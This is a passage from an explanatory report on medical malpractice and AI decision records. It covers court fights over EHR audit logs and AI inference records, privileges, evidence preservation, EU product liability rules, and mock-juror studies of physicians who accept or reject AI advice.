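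Chung could not produce a better log on her own. Under her license, she owned the health information she entered, but CureMD owned "all files, data, and other material and information" that its programs provided. She said she had asked CureMD for the audit material in December 2024 and January 2025 without success. The judge accepted that she did not have the records in the requested format and had no control over how CureMD managed them. He ordered her to forward the original files by March 12, 2026, and to sign anything CureMD needed to release its records.

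The plaintiffs also wanted Pasha to inspect the data at CureMD's offices for two hours. The judge could not order this because nobody had served CureMD with the necessary papers, but he left the plaintiffs free to ask again. He had already issued a subpoena on February 19 requiring CureMD to produce the logs for 2014 to 2023. It specified an unedited spreadsheet with exact times, users' identities and the revision history, including the entries for the June 2023 updates. His decision gives two different deadlines for CureMD, March 16 and March 19.

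The plaintiffs must pay CureMD's costs, partly because they had agreed to pay for the log and partly because Chung's conduct was not the reason they needed the vendor. Even by the earlier deadline, 13 months would have passed since they first asked the court for help.

The vendor's control could have hurt Chung as much as the plaintiffs. If she changed only typos and dates, a complete revision history would be her best evidence, and she couldn't get it. A physician in this position should first check whether the EHR has a built-in audit report, since certified products must be able to produce one. The Department of Health and Human Services has said that vendors may not block a provider's access to patient information they hold on the provider's behalf. Audit log entries about a patient arguably qualify, but a vendor could cite a license like Chung's to dispute this.

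### Live extraction and revision histories in Illinois

A plaintiff who distrusts the hospital's export can ask to watch staff produce a new one. The leading recent example is *Burnette v. Nockels* (2025), from the Appellate Court of Illinois. Marva Burnette's complaint alleges that surgeons at Loyola University Medical Center operated on her upper back instead of her lower back. Loyola produced a five-file audit log covering about nine months.

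Her technical consultant, Lee Neubecker, thought that Loyola had filtered the data. At least four standard fields were missing, and the entries showed only a few of the event types he usually found in logs from Epic's EHR. The log also stopped in January 2022, so it could not show whether anyone had changed the chart between then and its production for the lawsuit. He proposed to supervise while Loyola's staff extracted the full log from the live system, which he expected to take no more than three hours.

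Loyola replied that the log was complete for its dates and that the supposed gaps were periods when nobody had opened the chart, but it offered no sworn statement from its own IT staff to support this. The trial judge noticed the omission and ordered the inspection, and the appeals court upheld the order in December 2025. A short statement from an engineer listing the filters and explaining the missing fields might have changed the result.

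Both sides had also argued over whether HIPAA gives patients a right to their audit logs. The appeals court held that this made almost no difference, because the state's discovery rules govern what a party must produce in a lawsuit, and they cover anything relevant. The same reasoning should apply to AI records. A hospital that keeps its inference records outside the legal medical record may be able to leave them out when a patient asks for the chart, but it would still have to produce them in a lawsuit if they were relevant and not privileged.

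A court can order a hospital to hand over records it already has, but is less likely to make the hospital create new ones. In *Meherg v. Rush University Medical Center* (Appellate Court of Illinois, 2025), a mother alleged that negligence around her son's birth in 2014 had injured his brain. Rush produced access logs that it labeled "audit trails", but they showed only who had opened the chart and when. The mother wanted a record of each change. Rush answered that the chart already contained every version of each edited note, and that its software could not list the changes word for word.

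The trial judge ordered an inspection, which took place on video in February 2020 and showed why the choice of tool matters. Rush had generated its access logs from a separate database that copied data from the live system once a day. The live system had an "audit trail viewer", which Rush had not used for its earlier productions. The viewer showed whether a user had viewed, printed, exported or modified something, but not the wording of the changes.

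The judge nevertheless decided that Rush was withholding a revision history and, in January 2022, entered judgment against it on liability. The state supreme court ordered that judgment vacated and replaced with a contempt finding and a $50 penalty, which let Rush appeal. The appeals court watched the video and found no evidence that a word-for-word log existed. Federal rules then in force required a way to see the original data after a change, and keeping the old versions of a note satisfied them. The appeals judges thought that a word-for-word log would be useful and that Rush should produce one if it existed, but they would not require Rush to create one.

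However, the court said Rush had violated the discovery rules by neither producing the records in its second system, from Cerner, nor objecting to the request for them. This violation could not support the contempt finding because the issue had come up too late. The decision is not binding precedent in most later cases, but its distinction between finding a record and creating one is sensible.

### Asking for an AI system's records

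If a patient's lawyer asks only for "the audit trail", the hospital can answer completely and honestly without disclosing anything about the model. The request should name the inference records for a stated period, the alert log, the model's version, and the threshold and silencing rules in force. It should also cover copies held by vendors and the retention policy for each system.

In the missed sepsis alert case, the strict New York test might be easier to meet for the inference records than for the audit log. The physician can testify about the alert they dismissed at 03:07, but not about the score of 0.41 at 02:45, which produced no alert. Unless someone filed that score in the chart, the plaintiff is unlikely to get it from either the chart or the physician's deposition. The plaintiff could also explain precisely why the score matters, since it was calculated without a lactate result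 that the laboratory had already reported.

To request the logs, a lawyer has to know that a model was running. An alert in the chart is an obvious clue, but a low score that reassured the clinicians may leave no clue at all. The lawyer can try to find out by deposing an IT employee and asking which models processed the patient's data, where the outputs went, and who stores the records. One deposition may not be enough, because the witness may know about the EHR developer's models but not about a radiology tool that another department bought.

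Neubecker could call Loyola's export incomplete because he knew which fields Epic's audit logs normally contain. But hospitals and vendors have no common format for inference records, so an expert may not know what a complete record from a particular product looks like. The product's technical documentation would help, and the plaintiff should ask for it in the same request.

If the hospital never stored the output, the reasoning in the Illinois case suggests a court would hesitate to make the hospital create a substitute. The plaintiff could instead ask for the point-in-time data and access to the model version, so that an expert could re-run the model. The vendor would probably object that the model is a trade secret. A court can protect the secret by letting only the experts and lawyers see the model, but the plaintiff would still need to show that the re-run is worth the cost. A re-run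 by the plaintiff's expert also has all the weaknesses of one by the hospital.

### What peer-review and patient-safety privileges protect

Hospitals often resist discovery by arguing that the law keeps their internal reviews confidential. Most American states protect the work of peer-review committees so that doctors can criticize each other's care without creating evidence for a lawsuit. The protection generally covers the committee's discussions and conclusions, but it doesn't cover the facts of the patient's care.

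In the *De La Rosa* case, the hospital's lawyer had cut short the deposition of a doctor who was not a defendant, to protect quality-assurance information. The judge accepted that New York law protects formal peer review and conferences about deaths and complications, but ruled that the doctor still had to describe what he personally knew about the patient's care and confirm that general department policies existed. She ordered up to two more hours of testimony, with a referee present to rule on objections immediately.

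The committee's ratings and written reasons are probably protected, but the audit log, alert log and inference records are not, because the hospital created them during ordinary care and would have them even if no committee had met. A re-run made only for the committee is closer to its deliberations and may well be protected, though the data used in it would not be.

The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 adds a separate privilege for material that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organizations, which collect error reports and look for lessons in them. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other original records, and a separately kept record doesn't become privileged just because the hospital sends a copy to one of these organizations. So a hospital can report its analysis of a failed alert in confidence, but it can't make the alert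 log privileged by attaching it to the report.

New York's peer-review protection has an exception for statements made at a peer-review committee meeting by someone who later becomes a party to a lawsuit about the same care. If a physician tells the committee, "I never read the alert," and the patient then sues the physician, the patient's lawyer may be able to obtain that statement. Asking physicians for their account early is still worthwhile, but they should be able to get legal advice first.

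### Duties to preserve evidence

American courts generally require people and organizations to preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. A letter from a patient's lawyer is a clear sign of a possible lawsuit, and a serious, unexpected injury followed by an angry complaint from the family may be enough. Once this duty begins, the hospital has to stop any automatic deletion that would destroy relevant records, even if the ordinary retention period has ended.

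If a party loses evidence it should have kept, a court may allow an adverse inference, a conclusion that the evidence would have counted against that party. For lost electronic information, federal courts follow Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, the party must have intended to deprive the other side of the information before a judge can tell the jury to presume it was unfavorable. If the party was only careless, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the plaintiff present evidence about the loss.

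Most malpractice cases are in state courts, whose rules on lost evidence vary. New York's highest court held in *Pegasus Aviation v Varig Logistica* (2015) that ordinary negligence in losing evidence can justify an adverse inference if the other side proves that the evidence was relevant to its claim. If a party destroyed the evidence deliberately or through gross negligence, the court presumes that it was relevant.

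The reason why an inference record is missing can therefore decide how much its absence matters.

| Why the record is missing | Likely consequence in an American court |
|---|---|
| The software never stored it | Usually no penalty for losing evidence, though the plaintiff may argue that using such software was careless |
| The hospital deleted it on schedule before anyone expected a claim | Usually none, unless a law required the hospital to keep it longer |
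| The hospital expected a claim but forgot to stop automatic deletion | Measures to repair the harm; in New York, possibly an adverse inference |
| Someone deleted it to keep it out of the case | Adverse inference, and in serious cases judgment for the other side |
| The vendor deleted it | Depends on whether the hospital had control of it, and often on the contract |

A jury that draws an adverse inference still doesn't know what the missing record contained. If a hospital has deleted the record of the 02:45 run, the jury might assume that the model gave a high score and staff ignored it, when the real score was 0.41. The hospital could then lose the case because it deleted a record that would have helped it.

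When a record is missing, English courts look closely at whether anyone had a duty to create or keep it. Berz compares *Keefe*, in which an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements and the court therefore treated the worker's evidence about the noise more favorably, with *Shawe-Lincoln*, in which a call log was missing. Nobody had a duty to preserve that log, so its absence did not support the inference the claimant wanted. Berz argues that the same principles could apply to AI. The argument would be strongest if a law required the log and the log was meant to protect against the kind of harm the patient suffered.

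This is a scholar's argument and not yet a ruling, but it follows the cases closely. It also implies that a patient may gain little from a missing AI record if no rule or professional standard required one. Berz is more doubtful about res ipsa loquitur, the doctrine that some accidents are themselves evidence of negligence. A validated model will sometimes miss a sick patient even when everyone has been careful, so the miss alone does not establish fault.

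### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU addresses missing evidence in its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. The directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. A model marketed earlier stays under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification after that deadline could bring it under the new ones.

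Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer can likewise ask for evidence from the patient. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. It can also require the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, a power that would have helped in the New York case with the 192 pages of random characters. According to the Directive's recitals, disclosure can include documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has, which goes further than the Illinois judges did.

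Under Article 10, a court must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The recitals' example of the second situation is a product that cannot log its operation as EU or national law requires. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply to medical AI, a diagnostic tool that keeps no logs could therefore be presumed defective. A tool that logs outputs but not every input would be a harder case, because the Act does not clearly require it to log the inputs.

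The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. A presumption of defect doesn't prove that the defect harmed the patient, but the court also presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. If the vendor in the sepsis case refused to disclose its records of the 02:45 run, the court could presume that the model was defective. The vendor could still try to show that an earlier alert would have made no difference, for example because the patient had been on antibiotics since 02:15. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely.

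The Directive covers claims against manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain. It normally doesn't cover a hospital that only uses a model, but it does cover one that modifies a model enough to count as its manufacturer. Negligence claims against hospitals and physicians remain under national law. The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make evidence easier to obtain in such claims, but withdrew it. Berz suggests that European case law could still support presumptions in a patient's favor if a hospital breaks its logging duties under the AI Act. This is plausible but much less certain than the text of Article 10.

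### What to secure by contract

Several of the American disputes might have been shorter if someone had asked the vendor the right questions before buying the software.

| Problem in court | What to secure beforehand |
|---|---|
| The vendor owned the log files and the physician could not get them (*Peck*) | A right to copy every record about the provider's patients, delivered within a fixed number of days |
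| A conversion to PDF left unreadable pages (*Peck*) | Export in the original format, with a list explaining each field |
| The plaintiff's expert suspected filtering (*Burnette*) | An unfiltered export, or a list of the filters, with a technical witness to explain it |
| The two sides disputed for years whether the system could list changes word for word (*Meherg*) | The vendor's written list of the reports the system can produce, with a test export before purchase and after major updates |
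| Representatives did not understand log retention (*Harms*) | A written retention policy for each system and a named person who understands it |

For AI tools, the contract should name the inference records, because a vendor could describe them as its own product data. It should require the vendor to suspend deletion when the hospital gives notice of an incident, and to keep the model version that was in use. It should also specify who pays for searches and testimony. A small practice may have little power to change a large vendor's standard terms, but it can ask for a sample export and choose another product if the export is unusable.

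Leaving the records with the vendor is a poor strategy for a hospital, because the plaintiff can subpoena the vendor anyway, and the hospital might then learn what the model computed at the same time as the plaintiff. Some hospital lawyers may still prefer it, since a right to obtain the records may also create a duty to preserve them.

### What to preserve after an incident

The hospital should first send a written preservation notice to its IT department, the EHR developer and every AI vendor involved in the patient's care. The notice should specify the patient, the dates and the types of record, because a general instruction to "save everything" is easy to misunderstand. The hospital should prioritize the records that are kept for the shortest time, which are usually audio from AI scribes, screen recordings, chatbot conversations and temporary traces of model runs.

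Someone who was not involved in the care should then export the logs in their original format and keep an untouched copy. They should record the export time, tool and filters, list everyone who handled the files, and compute a hash of each file. Lawyers can work from PDFs made from a second copy. The paralegal in New York could have prevented much of the argument about who had created the files by sending the originals with her PDFs. The hospital should also save the model's settings and the state of the data it used, since both may change within days.

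The physician should not edit the original note, even to fix a typo. Any correction belongs in a new entry, marked as late and dated when it is written. The physician should also avoid opening the chart out of curiosity. Burnette's lawyers obtained an order for audit data extending beyond the end of her treatment, so a physician who reads the chart after being sued may have to explain why. Physicians should keep any chatbot conversations about the patient on their own phones until a lawyer has arranged a complete copy, because deleting them could do more damage than anything they contain.

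## How a recorded AI recommendation affects judgments of fault

A patient who obtains the logs still has to prove malpractice, which requires showing duty, breach, causation and harm. The table shows how each element applies to the invented case, in which the physician dismissed an alert at 03:07 and ordered blood cultures at 03:31.

| Element | What the patient must prove | What the logs can add | What needs other evidence |
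|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The physician was responsible for the patient's care | The physician's account opened the chart and placed orders | Whether a colleague who only glanced at the chart had taken on any responsibility |
| Breach | The care fell below the professional standard | The alert and the lactate result were available by 03:07 | What a competent physician would have done |
| Causation | Better care would probably have prevented the harm | Cultures came 24 minutes after the alert appeared | Whether 24 minutes made a medical difference |
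| Harm | The patient suffered an injury | Very little beyond what is in the chart | The cost of the injury in pain, lost income and future care |

Logs are most useful for judging breach, because breach depends on what the physician knew and did at the time, but they don't set the standard of care. In American trials, experts for each side tell the jury what other physicians would have done. German courts rely more on independent experts they appoint, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision and whether that opinion is logical.

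Precise times in a log can make causation look easier to prove than it is. Suppose 40 of 100 similar patients die with late antibiotics and 30 of 100 die with early ones. Earlier treatment would have saved 10 of the 40, so there is a 25% chance that the delay caused a particular death. That normally fails the civil standard of "more likely than not", even if the log proves the delay to the second. Some American states, however, allow compensation for a lost chance of survival.

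### Court cases about faulty software

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviews 803 court cases and examines 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside medicine. It identifies three main kinds of medical case.

Some patients sue over software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen made physicians think they had scheduled medication when they had not. Other cases concern software inside devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone reprogrammed an infusion pump incorrectly, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine.

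The remaining kind, in which a physician consults software before deciding, is the closest to the invented case. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a heart-screening program classed a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal". The physicians followed the result, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the license left the final decision to physicians.

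Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs struggle if they can't identify a specific defect in the software. They have to explain how and why the error occurred, as well as prove that the output was wrong. An inference record would help. If it showed that a program like HeartWise's had received the family history and still returned "normal", the plaintiff could focus on how the program handled that input. If the field was blank, the fault more likely lay with whoever collected or transferred the data.

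Models work better for some groups of patients than for others, so a plaintiff may struggle to prove that the physician should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient. An analysis of logs from many patients could show that the model performs poorly for that patient's group, but the treating physician would not normally have seen such an analysis. The hospital might have, so this evidence could matter more in a claim against the hospital.

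### Four combinations of advice and response

A physician can follow or reject advice that later turns out to be right or wrong. Each combination leads to a different dispute.

**The physician followed correct advice.** The patient can still be harmed by the illness itself or by a known complication of the right treatment. The log is then evidence in the physician's favor, because it shows that the software recommended the same treatment. The physician may still be at fault for poor execution, such as ordering the right antibiotic and not noticing for three hours that nobody had given it.

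When a physician followed wrong advice from the software, the dispute is about whether it was reasonable to rely on it, as in the *Sampson* case. Berz argues that it would ordinarily be reasonable to rely on a tool endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. The physician could still be negligent for using the tool on a type of patient it wasn't designed for, or for ignoring examination findings that contradicted it. A reviewer should therefore compare the patient with the tool's intended use and check which contrary results the physician had opened.

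A physician's defense is usually weakest when the physician rejected correct advice, because the log contains a warning that turned out to be true. Timing still matters. In the invented case, the physician dismissed the alert but ordered cultures 24 minutes later, so a lawyer who calls this "rejecting the AI" describes the response to the alert more accurately than the care the patient received.

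When a physician rejects wrong advice, the record normally helps the physician, and often no one sues. But a physician who correctly dismisses a sepsis alert as false may still have been negligent if they didn't examine the patient, whose lactate was high because of internal bleeding.

### Mock jurors and the cancer dose

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors judge a physician's decision to accept or reject an AI recommendation. They recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analyzed responses from 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used a program called Oncology-AI. The program recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks,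 or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' judgments matter because German courts give great weight to medical experts. A higher rating means participants thought the decision was more reasonable.

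| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as "60.07", which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

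Participants rated rejecting nonstandard advice and giving the standard dose no better than accepting the advice, and in 2020 they rated it slightly worse. These results don't support some legal scholars' expectation that physicians would be safest giving standard care, whatever the AI recommended. Rejecting standard advice got the lowest rating in all four groups, although among German adults it was not significantly lower than the ratings for accepting or rejecting nonstandard advice.

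The penalty for rejecting standard advice was much smaller in the later American sample. Accepting such advice scored 1.90 points higher than rejecting it in 2020, but only 0.71 points higher in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the later study also worded its question differently and told participants to imagine they were jurors, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three of their groups considered both the AI's advice and the standard of care. The German physicians' results also fit a simpler interpretation, that they preferred decisions that followed the AI and cared little whether the dose was standard. The statistical interaction that would distinguish these interpretations was not significant in that small sample.

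Every patient in both studies came to harm, so physicians who accepted the program's advice were always following wrong advice, and those who rejected it were always ignoring correct advice. The studies therefore don't cover physicians who accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Participants were surprisingly forgiving of physicians who followed wrong advice.

### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

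Radiology experiments give results closer to a verdict. Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with two lawsuits against radiologists, one over missed bleeding in the brain and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Some participants read nothing about AI, while others learned that an AI system had either found the abnormality or also missed it. Some of the latter group also received the system's error rates.

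*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a 2026 experiment in which the same group presented the brain case to 282 new participants. The AI had flagged the scan correctly, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already visible. The others read that the radiologist had looked at it first without the AI's result and then again with it.

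| What participants learned about the brain case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| 2025: no mention of AI | Over 56% |
| 2025: AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025: AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| 2025: AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| 2026: AI found it; radiologist read the scan once, after the AI | 74.7% |
| 2026: AI found it; radiologist read the scan before and after the AI | 52.9% |

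The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the differences in blame come from what participants knew about the AI and how the radiologist used it. Participants blamed the radiologist considerably more when the AI had correctly flagged the problem. When the AI made the same mistake, they blamed the radiologist only slightly less, unless they had been told the AI's error rate. Bernstein told Brown University that people may assume AI gets everything right, and that they have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes errors.

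The double-reading result is surprising because that radiologist was wrong twice. Participants may have taken the first reading as a sign of care or as proof of an independent opinion. A hospital can use double reading as a defense only if the software saved the first opinion before displaying the AI's result. The same record could hurt a radiologist who correctly suspected a bleed at first and then changed the report because the AI found nothing. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, nobody yet knows whether double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

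### What a flag means when the condition is rare

Error rates can change a juror's opinion, so it matters which rate the lawyers present. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of patients who have a condition, and 90% specificity, meaning that it leaves 90% of the others unflagged. These are realistic figures. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, cite a review that found 87% and 89% for AI reading chest X-rays. If 2% of patients have the condition, the results for 10,000 patients would be:

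| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are true, or about 16%. This share is the positive predictive value:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

= (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

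A plaintiff's lawyer could truthfully call the tool 90% accurate, since it was right for 9,000 of the 10,000 patients. A juror might then think the physician ignored a warning that was 90% likely to be true. The defense could also truthfully say that 84% of the flags are false. The term "false-alarm rate" is ambiguous, because it can mean the 10% of healthy patients who get a flag or the 84% of flags that are false. Physicians confuse these figures too. Berz notes that even well-trained professionals can read too much into a positive result when a condition is rare.

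The fact that 84% of flagged patients don't have the disease is a good defense for a physician who checked the patient and disagreed with the flag, but a poor one for a physician who didn't check, because the flag raised the probability of disease from 2% to 16%. If the disease is dangerous and checking takes two minutes, a 16% chance is enough reason to check.

The figure also applies only to an average flagged patient. If the patient already had a fever and low blood pressure, the physician might have put the probability at 30% before the flag. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the flag would raise it to about 79%. An expert who tells the jury that most flags are false should therefore explain whether that is true for patients like this one.

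A hospital can measure an alert's predictive value from its own logs if it links alerts to outcomes. Counting overrides isn't enough, because physicians sometimes dismiss true alerts. Comparing alerts with outcomes may also count a true alert as false if it led to successful treatment, such as early antibiotics that kept the patient from deteriorating.

### Whether physicians should defer to a more accurate system

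If the tool is more accurate than most physicians, a patient harmed after a physician rejected its advice could argue that any reasonable physician would have followed it.

Berz rejects this argument under English law. Declining to defer to the system is not negligent in itself, because negligence depends on whether the physician's decision was reasonable, not on whether the physician or the system performs better on average. A system that outperforms the average physician may not outperform a particular physician, and it may work badly for the patient's group. Physicians also need to be able to understand a recommendation in some way before they can be legally expected to follow it.

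In her view, a physician could have to justify rejecting a tool's advice if the tool was lawful and suitable for the patient, an authoritative body had endorsed it, and its output was interpretable. Findings specific to the patient or a known weakness of the tool could justify the rejection. As a tool becomes part of ordinary practice, courts would probably expect more physicians to explain why they rejected its advice.

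The main objection is that patients as a whole would do better if physicians always followed a system that is right more often than they are. Berz replies that negligence law protects individuals, and that a rule based on averages could sacrifice small groups for whom the system performs badly.

Average accuracy also doesn't settle who is right when the system and the physician disagree. Suppose the system gives the correct yes-or-no diagnosis for 92 of 100 patients and the physician for 90. They could both be right for 86 patients and both wrong for four. They would disagree on the other ten, with the system right in six cases and the physician in four. The system would still be more likely to be right in a disagreement, but its chance would be 60% rather than 92%, and a fact from the bedside that the system lacked could easily make the physician more likely to be right.

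This reply would be much weaker if the hospital's records showed that the system had been right in 95 of the last 100 disagreements. A hospital can know this only if it logs the physician's opinion, the system's output and the eventual diagnosis. These records would help a court more than general claims about whether AI is more accurate than doctors.

Berz's argument concerns legal doctrine in a country where judges normally decide malpractice claims without a jury. The American experiments suggest that jurors are more inclined to treat a physician's disagreement with a correct AI system as negligence.

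### The incentive not to log

Some physicians worry that a recorded disagreement with AI could expose them to legal risk. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 32.3% of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely were concerned about legal vulnerability when they overrode the AI. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) interviewed ten physicians, one of whom worried that documenting either acceptance or rejection of AI advice could affect their liability. In *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2023), Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, said it would not matter if a radiologist had been right to disagree with the AI 100 times, because the one mistake would be in the patient's file.

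This fear may affect care. Bernstein and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, once without AI and three times with AI results invented by the researchers. Twelve of the AI results were deliberately wrong. Before one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would be deleted, and before another that they would stay in the patient's file.

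When the AI wrongly called a healthy scan abnormal, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan 86.0% of the time if they expected the AI's result to be kept and 80.5% if they expected it to be deleted, compared with 51.4% without AI. When the AI wrongly called a scan normal, they missed more cancers if they expected its result to be kept (33.0% against 26.7%), but that difference could have been due to chance.

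The analysis covered only five radiologists, and eight images showed false alarms, so the gap between 80.5% and 86.0% amounts to about two readings out of 40. The wrong advice had a far larger effect than the record of it. Keeping a record might have a stronger effect in a real hospital, since nobody in the experiment could be sued. Having the AI draw a box around suspicious areas is an alternative to deleting the results. When it did so, the radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that it had wrongly called normal, even though they expected the results to be kept. That session always came last, however, so practice may have helped.

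Logging therefore exposes physicians when they reject correct advice, but it can also help them by proving that an approved tool made the same mistake they did or that no alert appeared. In the invented case, the log shows that the laboratory took 50 minutes and that the physician had no alert before 03:07. Without the log, the physician would have trouble proving either.

Even if a hospital keeps no log, the vendor or the chart may still have a record that the physician disagreed with the alert. The hospital would also lack the data it needs to show how often the alert was wrong.

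That false-alarm evidence answers Baird's concern better than the physician's personal record does. American courts generally don't let a party prove careful conduct on one occasion by showing careful conduct on others, so a judge might exclude the 100 correct disagreements. But how often the alert was false is relevant because it affects how any reasonable physician would have responded. This evidence is most persuasive if the physician knew about the false alarms at the time, for example from a monthly report on the ward's alerts.

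A reasoned override can help even more, because it concerns the specific patient. "Antibiotics since 02:15, examined at 02:50, blood pressure stable, repeat lactate at 04:00" would be a better entry than "already being treated." It identifies the information the physician used, and a reviewer can check each part against the chart. It also creates a commitment to repeat the lactate, and if nobody does, the note will help the plaintiff.

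None of the mock-juror experiments tested a written reason for dismissing an alert, so its effect on jurors is unknown. The double-reading result suggests that evidence of independent thought helps, but jurors could react differently to a detailed explanation that turned out to be wrong. Even if written reasons help, hospitals shouldn't require one for every dismissed alert. A physician who has to explain 40 dismissals a night will soon start pasting the same sentence, which a plaintiff's lawyer could use against them.

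### Sharing blame with the hospital and the developer

In *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), 66.0% of the American public and 57.3% of physicians held the physician responsible when AI-assisted care went wrong. Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the vendor responsible (43.8% vs. 32.9%).

Jurors who blame the AI may not end up blaming its maker. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault in accidents involving generative AI, such as a harmful weight-loss plan. About a third gave some of the blame to the AI system. When told that a system can't legally bear fault, they often moved that share to the victim and the person who had used the AI. The scenarios did not involve malpractice, but in a hospital the user would often be the physician.

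Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) warn in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* that physicians could become a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for systems they can't really control. They imagine a clinic that asks physicians only to check an AI's output and then gives them more patients because checking is quick. The physicians would then only have time to approve the suggestions.

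Logs could help a physician in that clinic. If the audit log showed that the physician had 90 seconds for each patient throughout the shift, the physician could argue that the hospital had made proper checking impossible. If there were a record of frequent false alarms, the physician could ask why the hospital had left the alert unchanged. The physician and the hospital may therefore disagree about which records to present, and the physician can't count on the hospital's lawyer to look for this evidence.

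### How far the experiments carry over to real trials

The experiments are hard to check against real verdicts. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) examines a selection of 12 American lawsuits and 19 reported harms involving medical AI. It draws particular attention to insurers that use AI to deny claims, which is very different from a physician dismissing an alert.

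The experiments leave out much of what happens in a courtroom. Participants read a short summary alone, with no opposing experts and no discussion with other jurors. In the chemotherapy study by Tacconelli and colleagues, they also learned that the physician's decision had caused the harm, which the parties often dispute at trial. The summaries also described what the AI had recommended and how the physician had responded, which lawyers in a real case might spend days trying to establish from the logs.

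The effects could be larger or smaller in a real trial. If potential jurors favored the patient at the rates in the 2026 radiology experiment, a randomly drawn jury of 12 would have about a 94% chance of starting with a majority for the patient after a single reading, but only about 47% after a double reading. If juries tend to follow their initial majority, the 22-point difference in individual judgments could become a much larger difference in verdicts. A good defense expert could shrink the difference by explaining at length why most flags are false. The participants who read a one-page summary never heard such an explanation.

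The direction of the findings is more reliable than the percentages. Three separate samples of American adults judged physicians more harshly for rejecting correct advice than for following wrong advice, in cases involving cancer treatment or radiology. Nobody has run a comparable test with a sepsis alert, which the physician may have had four seconds to consider on a night with dozens of other alerts.

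Most malpractice claims settle without reaching a jury, but lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind, as Tobia and colleagues point out. A record that a physician disagreed with a correct alert could therefore increase the settlement amount, even if no juror ever sees it.

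## Whether audit records improve clinicians' trust and oversight

Lawyers and review committees use decision logs after something has gone wrong. Logs would be much more useful if they also helped clinicians judge when to follow an AI's advice and when to reject it, but there is little evidence on whether they do. The studies below tested live displays, performance feedback and AI safety checks. None of them compared clinicians who could open a decision log with clinicians who could not, so their evidence about logs is only indirect.

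### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A log could improve any of these outcomes without improving the others.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How the measure can mislead |
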